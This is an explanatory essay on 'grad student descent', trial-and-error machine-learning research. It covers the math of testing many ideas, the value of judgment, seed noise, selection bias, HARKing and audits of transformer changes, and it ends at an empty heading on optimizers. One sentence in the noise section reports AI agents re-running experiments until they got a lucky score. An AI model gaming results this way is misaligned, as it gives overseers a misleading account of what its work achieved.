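# Grad student descent: how far trial and error explains AI research progress, and whether understanding can beat it

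## What grad student descent means

Grad student descent is a joke name for a common way of improving machine-learning systems, in which a researcher changes something, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats. The researcher doesn't need a theory of why a change should help. The name is a pun on gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks, and refers to the junior researchers who tend to do this work. People in the field have since extended the term to how AI research as a whole advances, which raises the question of how much progress comes from trying many things and how much from knowing what to try.

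### The pun and where it came from

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training means finding good weights. For that the trainer needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones on a set of examples, and a way of lowering it. Gradient descent lowers it with calculus. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight, and the slope in any direction equals the gradient's length times the cosine of the angle between the two, as *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) derives. That cosine is smallest directly opposite the gradient, so the steepest way down lies there, and each step moves the weights a little in that direction:

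$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Most networks train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a variant that needs less computation because it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

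Somebody still has to pick the learning rate and the architecture, meaning how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. Gradient descent does not learn these inputs to the learning algorithm. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) call them hyperparameters in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a prize talk on automating such choices, and note that a modern model can have dozens. The joke's analogy fails here, because gradient descent works out which way is downhill before taking a step, while a student with an idea for a new layer usually has no slope to consult and has to build the layer and train the network again to find out whether it helps.

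The phrase dates from 2011 at the latest. Wiktionary's entry for *graduate student descent* attributes it to the computer scientist David McAllester, citing slides from December 2011 in which Nicolas Pinto quoted McAllester using it, and a 2015 tweet in which Tim Vieira remembered hearing "Graduate Descent" from McAllester in 2011. The earliest dated use in the entry is a tweet from April 6, 2011 by Kat Scott, who called it the phrase of the day and defined it as "Optimization through graduate student tweaking." McAllester may have coined the phrase or repeated one already in use. Mark Saroufim, a machine-learning engineer who used the phrase in a 2021 essay, told Software Engineering Daily (2021) that he had coined it, and he may have come up with it independently of the earlier uses.

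*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest definition of grad student descent, a pun it calls "cheesy". A lab hands the search for an architecture or hyperparameters to several graduate students. They start from a baseline or an earlier record-holding system, measure its performance and modify it by trial and error, "without a sound hypothesis". When a modification brings a marginal improvement, they continue in that direction until they reach a local optimum, where no further small change helps. The result is often publishable at that point, and somebody supplies an explanation only then.

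### The loop in four steps

Grad student descent is a loop in which a researcher proposes changes, chooses which to test, runs the tests, and keeps or discards each change based on the result. Proposing and choosing are separate steps when there are more ideas than computers to try them on, as is usual for most researchers, though they look like one step when a single person tinkers with one model. Testing usually takes the most computation because, in the traditional routine Jamieson and Talwalkar describe, every configuration needs a full training run before anyone learns anything from it.

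Researchers need a score to decide whether to keep a change. The loss on the training examples is a poor one, because a network can nearly memorise them. They therefore hold some examples back from training as a validation set and compare versions of the model on those. It is good practice to reserve a separate test set for a single measurement at the end.

In an invented example, a student has an image classifier with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output). At a learning rate of 0.1, it misclassifies 6.0% of the validation images. The student proposes a lower rate and has time for two runs, so they train the network from scratch at 0.01 and again at 0.001. The error rates are 5.2% and 7.1%, so the student keeps 0.01. Next the student proposes a third hidden layer. At the new learning rate, the deeper network's error rate is 5.5%, worse than 5.2%, so the obvious move is to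 remove the layer.

That would be a mistake if the deeper network only needed a different learning rate. If the student also tries 0.003 and the error falls to 4.7%, the layer stays. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning for practitioners, uses a nearly identical example. The number of layers is a "scientific" hyperparameter, one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. The learning rate is a "nuisance" hyperparameter, which needs separate tuning at each depth to make the comparison fair. Anything the experimenter holds constant to save money is "fixed", and the conclusions may then hold only at that value. Google, too, recommends a loop of four steps: pick a goal, design a round of experiments, learn from the results, and decide whether to adopt the change. Gencoglu and colleagues' students keep whatever raises the score and move on, whereas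 Google wants the experimenter to learn something about the problem from each round and to adopt a change only on evidence stronger than one lucky run.

*Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which gives "Grad Student Descent" and "Babysitting" as other names for manual search, describes a small, real case. The task was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The author looked up a published network with two hidden layers of 512 units each, which had reached 98.40% accuracy on the test set, and trained one of the same shape. When it did poorly, the author changed the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, from relu to tanh, another common choice, and went with that. The author calls this "classic manual search" and gives no reason for expecting tanh to do better.

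### Three uses of the phrase

The phrase most often means setting hyperparameters by hand. Wiktionary defines it that way and quotes the machine-learning writer Chip Huyen, who in 2019 described it as arguably the most popular approach among people who skip systematic tuning. Jamieson and Talwalkar use it to label a chart of learning rate against weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero), where five numbered dots mark full training runs and the word "next?" appears beside them. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) observed that hand-tuning gave the best results of the time for many applications. It also cautioned that hand-tuning could make comparisons unfair, since people may tune familiar methods more skilfully and try harder with methods they like.

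Others use the phrase as a criticism. Gencoglu and colleagues use it to criticize HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), in which a researcher finds that something works, makes up a reason, and writes the paper as if the reason had come first. Whether the improvements are real is a separate question that concerns the testing step. Saroufim objected to the career incentives. In the passage from his essay reproduced in Changelog's *Machine Learning*, he says that graduate student descent is easy to divide among however many students or employees a lab has, and is more likely to lead to publication or promotion than an uncertain project. *Inside AI/ML* (2021), a notice of a discussion with Saroufim that March, includes the thought behind this objection, that an idea guaranteed to work is engineering and no longer research.

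Both complaints support the view that trial and error improves AI systems. Saroufim calls the method one of the most reliable ways of getting record performance, and Gencoglu and colleagues grant that manual discovery has succeeded in several applications. They object to what it does to science and to scientists.

People also use the phrase as an informal model of how the whole field progresses. They do this in talks, interviews and comment threads, without defining what counts as a step or how to measure one. One example comes from the discussion under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (April 27, 2023), in which Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that large language models would level off before they transformed the world. Readers disagreed about whether progress in algorithms comes in jumps. One held that deep learning had developed quickly but without a discontinuity,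 by accumulating small gains in optimizers, architectures, starting weights and the like, and that people jokingly called this graduate student descent. The same reader applied the idea to forecasting, suggesting that a future approach closer to the brain could well follow the same course once it took off.

Kaiming He, an MIT professor known for influential work on image recognition, developed the analogy further for newcomers at a 2024 workshop. *ML Research, via the Lens of ML* (He, 2024) describes research as "SGD in a chaotic landscape". The researcher sees only the nearby ground and has to guess at the rest. Small steps carry low risk and low return, while large ones end in either a high return or failure. One person's path is a short stretch of what He calls "Community SGD", the descent that everybody makes together. He offered this as career advice, not as a measurement.

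By 2026 people were building software to do grad student descent automatically. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had made a system called autoresearch, in which a single AI agent (a language model run in a loop with tools for writing code and running experiments) keeps improving one piece of code along one path. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that he next wanted many agents to explore different changes in parallel, with the most promising ideas moving up to larger and larger models. He wanted to emulate "a research community" rather than a single PhD student. Jamieson and Talwalkar had heard that developers of large language models already work in a similar way, training several small models, enlarging the best, and then enlarging the best of those.

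### From undirected search to understanding

The metaphor becomes a testable claim once we ask how researchers choose the next trial. Approaches to research lie on a scale according to how much knowledge goes into that choice. Undirected search is at the bottom, because it uses no knowledge and in effect picks the next trial at random. Search guided by research taste is higher up. Experienced researchers skip most of the candidates, often without being able to say exactly why, and so have a higher hit rate, which is the share of tested ideas that give a real improvement. Understanding-driven research is at the top, where researchers use an explanation of why methods work to predict what to try. To set the student's learning rate, a researcher using undirected search would pick a number at random, one relying on taste would start near a value that had worked for similar networks, and one relying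 on understanding would calculate the rate from the network's design and check it with one run.

Trial and error therefore includes more than random search. AI could advance by trial and error even if no researcher picks experiments blindly.

One way to measure the value of a little knowledge is to count the extra trials needed to match it. Bayesian optimization is a family of programs that fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to select the next configuration. These programs use little knowledge of the problem, only the results of earlier trials and some general assumptions about how smoothly scores vary. Jamieson and Talwalkar describe a comparison on 117 tuning problems in which two such programs beat random search but lost to random search running at twice the speed. On that test, the extra knowledge was worth less than doubling the number of trials. The 2013 study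 of catastrophic forgetting likewise found that random search matched the best results on its tasks, and its experimenters saw no reason to use a more sophisticated method.

I think results like these still depend on the knowledge of whoever drew up the list of things to try, even though they can make knowledge seem unnecessary.

People had already set the ranges for the random draws. Ten values for each of twelve hyperparameters make a trillion combinations, and Google advises against searching the whole space without human guidance because no algorithm can yet do it efficiently. Google adds that the design of the search space can matter quite a bit, and in most automated searches somebody designs it by hand, so people supply much of the knowledge before the first trial.

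The same holds for people at their least scientific. The student in the invented example tried learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001 but never considered 400. The MNIST experimenter started from a network that already worked, and the graduate students described by Gencoglu and colleagues start from the last record-holder. People also learn from their trials. Google tells practitioners to spend most of their time on gaining insight and comparatively little on improving the validation score, because knowing which settings matter narrows later searches. He's advice to newcomers includes predicting the outcome of each experiment before running it, and anyone who tracked how often they were right would have a rough measure of their own place on the scale.

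Every real researcher uses some judgment in choosing what to try, and the question is how much it helps. The answer affects forecasts of AI progress. If judgment adds little, the pace depends mainly on how many experiments the available computers can run, and AI systems that take over research will soon hit that limit. If taste or understanding can cut the number of trials many times over, AI systems with better judgment than people could greatly speed up progress on the same hardware.

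## The mathematics of trying many ideas

The value of judgment depends on how far a researcher could get without it, just by running more tests. Economists have worked out how quickly the returns to extra tests shrink, and a short calculation shows how many extra ideas or tests make up for worse judgment.

The simplest model treats each idea as a random draw. An idea has some value, such as how much it would cut a network's error rate, and the researcher learns that value only by testing the idea. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) uses this model to compare product ideas from people with ideas from language models. A company can discard poor product ideas, so success depends on the best idea rather than the average one. The best idea improves if there are more ideas, if they are better on average, or if they vary more.

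*AIM* (2026), which concerns the management of ideas in automated research, puts the goal of such research in the same form. If a program tests ideas $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $f(x)$ is the score that idea $x$ reaches once the program has built and tested it, the goal is to make

$$\max_{1 \le i \le n} f(x_i)$$

as large as possible within a fixed number of experiments or hours. Assume for now that a test reveals an idea's exact value, although real tests are noisy.

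### The best of N draws

Suppose a researcher tests N ideas in random order and keeps a record of the best so far. The first idea always sets the record. The second beats it with probability 1/2, the third beats both with probability 1/3, and the i-th sets a new record with probability 1/i, because each of the first i ideas is equally likely to be the best of them. This holds whatever the distribution of values, as long as the draws are independent and there are no ties. The economist Samuel Kortum used the argument to count patents, as Kortum (1994) explains in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*. The expected number of records is the sum of these probabilities:

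$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \approx \ln N + 0.577$$

The sum is about 5.2 for 100 ideas, 7.5 for 1,000 and 9.8 for 10,000. Someone who tests 10,000 ideas can therefore expect fewer than ten records, more than half of them in the first hundred tests.

To turn the number of records into a value for the best idea, we need to know how big each improvement is. Under an exponential distribution, small gains are common and large ones rare, and the probability that an idea is worth more than x is $e^{-x}$, if we measure x in multiples of the average idea. This distribution has a convenient property. However good the current record is, an idea that beats it does so by one mean unit (the value of an average idea) on average. The first idea is also worth one unit on average, so the expected value of the best idea equals the expected number of records:

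$$E[\text{best of } N] = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

The best of 100 ideas is worth about 5.2 average ideas, the best of 1,000 about 7.5, and the best of 10,000 about 9.8. Every tenfold increase in testing adds the value of another 2.3 average ideas. Testing 10,000 ideas instead of 100 takes a hundred times as much work but less than doubles the value of the best one.

Extra tests pay off much better if values follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution:

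$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge x_{\min}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ is the smallest possible value and α is the tail exponent. Very good ideas are more common when α is small. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the typical best of N from this formula. The probability that all N draws fall below some value m is $F(m)^N$, where F(m) is the probability that one draw does. Setting $F(m)^N$ to one half and solving for m gives the median:

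$$m = x_{\min}\left(1 - 2^{-1/N}\right)^{-1/\alpha} \approx x_{\min}\left(\frac{N}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The value of the best idea therefore grows as N to the power 1/α. With α = 3, testing ten times as many ideas multiplies that value by about 2.15, however many the researcher has already tested.

The table gives the expected best idea under both distributions and under the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

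| Ideas tested | Normal (standard deviations above the average) | Exponential (multiples of the average idea) | Power law with α = 3 (multiples of the average idea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 9.8 | 19.4 |

With 100 ideas, the power law yields less than the exponential. It starts to yield more at around 400 ideas, and yields twice as much at 10,000. A lab that has tested only a hundred ideas would struggle to tell from its results which of the two it faces, even though that determines whether a hundred times more computing power would be worth paying for.

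### Why the tail matters

The tail of a distribution is the part far above the average, where the best ideas are. Its importance for research came out of a puzzle about the US economy. Kortum (1997) noted in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* that research employment had grown sixfold over four decades, while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. If each researcher had kept producing improvements at the same rate, both should have risen sharply.

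Kortum's explanation is that a new technique earns a patent only if it beats the best existing one, which becomes less likely as the best improves. More and more researchers are then needed to produce the same number of patents each year. For productivity to keep growing at a constant percentage, each patent must also bring the same percentage improvement on average, however advanced the technology already is. Kortum proved that only a Pareto distribution has this property. In that case

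$$\text{growth rate of the best} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the total number of draws}}{\alpha}$$

If α is 2 and the total number of ideas ever tested grows by 4% a year, the best technique improves by about 2% a year. With an exponential tail, the same growth would improve the best technique by a fixed amount each year, so the percentage improvement would shrink towards zero.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones found it uncomfortable to rest economic growth on such a specific assumption. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), he proves a more general result. For any continuous distribution, after a large number N of draws, the probability that the next draw beats the current best is 1/N on average. The shape of the distribution's tail determines how fast the best draw must rise to keep that probability falling as 1/N. For a normal distribution, the best rises with the square root of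 log N. For a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normally distributed, it rises faster than log N but slower than any power of N. For the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, it rises only with the logarithm of log N, so even enormous increases in testing barely improve it.

Jones then shows that thin tails, which fall off quickly like those of the normal and exponential distributions, allow steady growth if the number of ideas grows fast enough. Suppose each idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of $m$ ingredients, so there are $2^m$ possible recipes. Under an exponential tail, the best recipe improves with the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is proportional to $m$. If researchers add ingredients at a constant percentage rate, productivity grows at that rate too.

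Patent counts give some evidence on which account is right. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of patents, which fitted the figures available at the time, since US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 they received 186,000 a year. Jones observes that under a thin tail, steady growth needs a rising flow of new ideas, because a typical one is only slightly better than the last. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise in patents, so Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers had identified by comparing each patent's text with earlier and later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the century but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, so it fits neither model neatly. Jones concludes only that the evidence appears more consistent with thin tails.

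Brute force looks hopeless when tails are thin, because 30 ingredients already make about a billion recipes and no laboratory can test that many. Jones replies that most recipes don't need to be tested. He repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, and compares researchers to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move without examining most of the alternatives. In effect, Jones's thin-tailed economy keeps growing because people use judgment to reject nearly all bad ideas with almost no effort.

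Software companies have run enough experiments to measure the tail of the distribution of idea quality directly. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analysed 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, each comparing a changed version with the existing one on different users. Their main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Most changes made almost no difference, and the standard deviation of the measured effects was 0.063%, but the largest measured gain was 1.525%. After allowing for measurement error, they estimated a tail exponent of 1.15. If the tail keeps the same shape for larger gains, testing ten times as many ideas would make the best one about 7.4 times as good. They recommend that Bing test more ideas with fewer users each.

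This is the best evidence here that brute force can be worthwhile, but it comes from a mature product where engineers had already made most of the obvious improvements. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating to newer products or other settings. The distribution of effects from changes to a search engine may well have a different tail from the distribution for changes to a neural network.

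### Improving one step at a time

Researchers doing grad student descent seldom pick a single winner from a batch of ideas. They keep every change that helps and build the next one on top. If p is the hit rate, g is the average percentage gain from a hit, and both stay constant, then n tests multiply performance on average by

$$(1 + pg)^n$$

With a hit rate of 10% and an average gain of 2%, 100 tests improve performance by about 22%. The hit rate varies widely between automated systems. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes one success in about ten ideas and mentions another system with 21 successes in about 5,000. At the second rate, 100 tests with the same average gain would improve performance by less than 1%.

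A constant hit rate is unrealistic over long periods because researchers use up the easy gains. In the record-setting argument, for example, the i-th test has a 1/i chance of being an improvement. A lab that runs 1,000 tests a year would then make about 7.5 improvements in its first year, 0.7 in its second and 0.1 in its tenth. To make another 0.7 improvements, it has to run as many tests as in all previous years combined. Steady progress therefore requires the number of tests to grow exponentially, which is Kortum's result again.

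That example is too pessimistic for a system with many parts. Kortum's economy contains many kinds of product, each with its own record, and AI researchers can likewise improve the optimizer, the architecture and the training data separately. If the lab divides its 1,000 tests a year equally among 50 parts, it makes about 180 improvements in the first year and 34 in the second. Each improvement helps only one part, so these totals are not directly comparable with those for the undivided system. The hit rate still falls quickly, from 18% to 3.4%, unless researchers find new parts to work on.

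### Choosing before testing

So far the researcher has tested every idea. Now suppose there is enough computing power for one test, and a judge, who could be a person or a program, first gives each of N ideas a score. Call the score S and the true value V, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The quality of the judge is the correlation r between S and V, which is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they are perfect. If both follow a normal distribution jointly, we can write

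$$V = rS + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε stands for everything about the idea that the judge failed to foresee. It is independent of the score and averages zero. The judge picks the idea with the highest score. On average that score is the expected maximum of N normal draws, which the table above lists and which we can call $M_N$. The unforeseen part averages out, leaving

$$E[V_{\text{chosen}}] = r \, M_N$$

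A judge with r = 0.2 who chooses among 1,000 ideas gets 0.2 × 3.24, or about 0.65 standard deviations above the average idea. A judge with r = 0.4 who chooses among only 10 gets nearly as much, 0.4 × 1.54, or about 0.62. The weaker judge needs about 570 ideas to match the better judge's 10, so doubling r is worth about 57 times as many ideas. This ratio grows with the size of the pool, because the expected maximum of normal draws rises so slowly. To match the better judge's choice from 100 ideas, the weaker judge would need about two million.

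These ratios depend heavily on the tail of the score distribution, and the hundredfold figure applies to the normal distribution. Suppose instead that scores follow an exponential distribution and an idea's average value still rises linearly with its score, with slope r. The weaker judge then needs only about 72 ideas to match the better judge's choice from 10. If scores follow a power law with α = 3, the weaker judge needs about 34. Trying many ideas is a better substitute for judgment when the tail is fat, meaning that it falls off slowly, as a power law's does.

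The same formula shows how many tests judgment can save, which matters more when ideas are easy to come up with but take a lot of compute to test. Someone who tests random ideas from a normal distribution and keeps the best needs two or three tests to do as well, on average, as a judge with r = 0.2 who picks one idea out of 1,000. Matching a judge with r = 0.4 takes about six random tests, and matching one with r = 0.7 takes a little over 50. If every test uses the same amount of compute, these numbers are compute multipliers, meaning how many times as much experiment compute one researcher needs as another to reach the same score. They apply when the judge runs only one test and would be different if the judge could run more.

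Mediocre judgment therefore saves little testing in this model, while very good judgment saves a lot. People's actual judgment may be closer to mediocre, since Azevedo and colleagues report that Bing's engineers found it very hard to predict which changes would work.

Researchers with better judgment still need to test their ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024) model research as a search in which researchers run possible tests in the order ranked by a predictive model. More accurate predictions shorten the search and make success more likely, but these gains may not appear without enough investment in the capacity to test the predictions.

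### The same calculation for drug discovery

Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation, even though the tools improved enormously. Combinatorial chemistry, for instance, let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) asked what could have cancelled out these gains.

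Their model is close to the one above. Each candidate drug has a score on a laboratory or animal test and a true value in patients. The two follow a joint normal distribution, and their correlation is the test's "predictive validity". A company selects the candidates that score above a threshold, which it can set higher if it can screen more candidates. Scannell and Bosley then calculated what share of the selected candidates would be good enough to succeed.

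Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, increased that share more than screening ten times as many candidates did. In some cases a 0.1 change could offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a 0.1 difference as experimental noise but regard a tenfold increase in screening as a major advance.

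They also looked at companies that use several tests in a row, assuming that a tenth of all candidates were good and that the top tenth on each test passed. One test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good drug per 14 candidates screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 found one per 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 found one per 70. In both cases, a larger share of the chosen drugs were bad than with the single test. With four tests, raising each correlation from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the number of candidates screened per good drug from about 739 to 22 and raised the share of good drugs among the final choices from 48% to 91%.

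Screening more candidates hardly helped when the correlation was very low. The formula $r M_N$ gives the same result, because r multiplies whatever a larger pool adds. A lab with poor judgment therefore gains little from many new ideas, and the gain grows as its judgment improves.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug research became less efficient because it used up its best tests. A disease with a highly predictive animal model soon gets a good treatment, so researchers move on to diseases whose models predict poorly. This fits some of the history. In the most productive decades of drug discovery, researchers tried few compounds but often observed their effects directly in patients. Approvals also picked up from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better models for certain cancers and rare genetic diseases. None of this tests the explanation directly, since companies rarely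 know how well their models' results correlate with results in patients, and Scannell and Bosley admit that any estimate is at best an educated guess. The calculation shows only that a small decline in the quality of prediction could have cancelled out huge gains in the number of candidates.

### Ideas that build on each other and trials that teach

All these models treat ideas as independent draws from a pool that never changes, but one discovery often makes others possible. Kortum left out such spillovers for simplicity, and suggested adding them by letting each success improve the pool later researchers draw from. Jones includes them in part, because a new idea can become an ingredient in later recipes. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. In the step-by-step model, an invention that makes others possible gives researchers a new part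 to improve, and the hit rate on a new part starts high.

Jones also assumes that similar recipes are no closer in value than dissimilar ones. If similar ideas do tend to have similar values, testing one gives evidence about others that haven't been tested. The graduate students whom Gencoglu and colleagues describe use this when they continue in a direction that has just worked. A failure can also be informative if it rules out a whole family of changes.

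In the formula for choosing, learning from test results raises r. If early results raise a judge's correlation from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected value of the next choice from 1,000 fresh ideas doubles from 0.65 to 1.30 standard deviations. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) applies this principle to AI systems that do research. Its method trains the selection step on past proposals and their outcomes, to guide which new candidates get a resource-intensive test. To make the ideas themselves vary more, it limits how much the language model is told about the task when generating them, because detailed information can tie the model to familiar approaches.

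Undirected search benefits when ideas build on each other, because a researcher who picks tests at random still draws from the improved pool. But that researcher ignores the results of earlier trials. The independent-draws model therefore understates the advantage of a researcher who learns from results, and does so by more with every informative test.

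## How testing goes wrong: noise, selection and small-scale results

The calculations so far left out the noise in real tests. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. With a different seed, the same network gets a slightly different score. Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the randomness, because a computer may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found that scores varied almost as much with a fixed seed as they did when the seed changed too.

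### The best of a hundred useless changes

Suppose a student tests 100 changes that do nothing, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 100 will score about 2.5 above average by luck. If the student publishes that change as an improvement of 2.5, anyone who repeats the experiment should expect no improvement.

Lucky results also accumulate in grad student descent. A student who runs the baseline once and adopts every change that beats the best score so far will adopt about four of the 100 useless changes. The inflated record then makes real improvements harder to detect. A change that truly adds 1 has only a 7% chance of beating a record of 2.5 on a single run. Some AI agents have similarly raised their scores by re-running an experiment until they got a lucky result.

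Repeating each test with several seeds reduces the noise. The average of k runs has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the best of the 100 changes looks 1.25 better with four runs per change and 0.5 better with 25. This takes 4 or 25 times as much compute. Running every change once and then repeating only the winner with new seeds takes less compute. The student has to leave the first run out of the new average, because luck in that run helped the change win.

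Rerunning a change with new seeds won't reveal whether it just happens to suit the validation set. That set is a finite sample, and every run is scored on the same examples. The student can check with a fresh test set, but only once, because using the result to choose another change turns the test set into a second validation set.

The third safeguard is to decide in advance how big a gain must be to count. A common rule accepts a gain that luck alone would produce at most 5% of the time. But if 100 useless changes are tested, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or over 99%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold from about 1.6 standard deviations to 3.3. The stricter rule also rejects more good ideas. A change with a true gain of 2 standard deviations passes the lower threshold 64% of the time and the higher one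 only 10% of the time.

In practice some changes do help. If true values and noise both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations τ and σ, then on average

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{measured gain}$$

where both gains are relative to the average idea. When the noise is as large as the real differences between ideas, half of the winner's apparent lead is real. As a field matures and the remaining improvements get smaller, τ shrinks, and a larger part of each measured gain is luck unless researchers also reduce the noise.

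### Explanations and leaderboards

A researcher who hypothesises after the results are known can explain why any method won, even if it won by luck, so the explanation is not evidence that the gain is real. Gencoglu and colleagues connect this habit with what they call "SotA-hacking". A team can claim a state-of-the-art (SotA) result by using extra training data, combining several models, or comparing its method with a poor implementation of a rival.

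They also suspect that most researchers in effect use the test set as a validation set, because a method that falls short of the record is hard to publish. As evidence, they cite Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and found that accuracy dropped by 4% to 15%. Researchers later attributed a similar drop on ImageNet, a larger collection, to slightly harder images, so reuse of the test set may explain only part of the drop.

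Gencoglu and colleagues propose "results-blind" review, in which reviewers judge the hypothesis and planned experiments before anyone runs them, and the paper is published whatever the outcome. Other teams could then learn about failures and stop re-implementing methods already found not to work. The researchers concede that this wouldn't suit all machine-learning research, mainly because good reviewers are scarce.

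A method that works is useful even if its inventors explain it wrongly, because its error rate on new data doesn't depend on the explanation. But for many published improvements, nobody outside the original team had checked whether the method worked.

### Audits of network designs

Researchers audit published improvements by rebuilding many of them and comparing them under the same conditions. The early audits tested variants of the LSTM (long short-term memory), the usual design for language models before the transformer. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) tuned eight variants separately on speech, handwriting and music. After 5,400 runs, none was significantly better than the standard version.

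Melis and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with the recurrent highway network and NAS, two newer designs that had beaten it in published results. NAS was the best of thousands of candidates in an automated search. They gave all three models the same number of weights and had a program tune the settings of each. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On a standard collection of text, the LSTM reached 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. The best published scores for models of about that size had put the LSTM last at 69.0, behind NAS at 64.0 and the highway network at 65.4. Tuning improved the LSTM by more than ten points and the newer designs by only three or four, probably because their inventors had already tuned them. On another dataset, the LSTM and the highway network were about level.

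The tuning program also chose its best models by noisy scores, so Melis and colleagues retrained them with new seeds. The winning run had been about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. The program needed about 1,500 trials for one of the models, and if all of those settings had been equally good, the winning run would have beaten the average rerun by more than three standard deviations. The program was therefore selecting mostly for better settings rather than for lucky runs.

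Researchers soon proposed dozens of changes to the transformer as well. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt a wide range of them in one code base, using a baseline with 223 million weights and mostly keeping the settings fixed. To measure the noise, they ran the first eighth of training five times for each variant. Most changes gave no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small changes, or made the model larger or slower, or came from the same code base that the team used. That last group suggests that some gains depend on unreported details of the code.

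One could object that the auditors may have made mistakes in rebuilding the changes, or that each change needed its own settings. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, which lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. The audit found some clear successes. The activation function SwiGLU, for example, lowered the loss to 2.127, a gain about ten times the run-to-run variation, and has since become standard in language models.

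Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, testing 19 other changes, most of them newer, against a baseline that included SwiGLU. Their models had 1.2 billion weights, and the score was average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, and six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that. But 19 comparisons carry a 62% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level, and only two changes passed after a Bonferroni correction. When they retrained some of the changes at 3 billion weights, HybridNorm, one of the two that had passed, broke down during training with all three seeds.

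| Change | What it alters | Gain at 1.2 billion weights (points) | Gain at 3 billion weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets weak attention weights to zero | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Where the network rescales its signals | 0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Rescales two inputs to attention | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Rescales signals before and after each block | 0.51 | 0.99 |
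| ReLU² | The activation function | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Reduces the weight of distracting words | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Attention inputs and activation function | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | Both attention changes together | 0.23 | 1.18 |

Attention, which several of these changes alter, is the transformer's mechanism for combining information from different words. By the strictest count, one of the 19 changes succeeded. The results in the table suggest that this count is too strict. All seven changes that finished training at the larger size beat the baseline there, although six of them had missed the corrected threshold at the smaller size. All seven comparisons use the same single run of the larger baseline, so if that run came out low by chance, every change would look good. But if the noise is similar at both sizes, the run would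 have had to come out more than four standard deviations too low to account for even the smallest gain.

Zhao and colleagues also tested every change with the baseline's settings, which penalises any change that needs a different learning rate. Their results depended on the choice of score too. One replacement for the usual attention formula ended with a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower.

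### The re-test of optimizers

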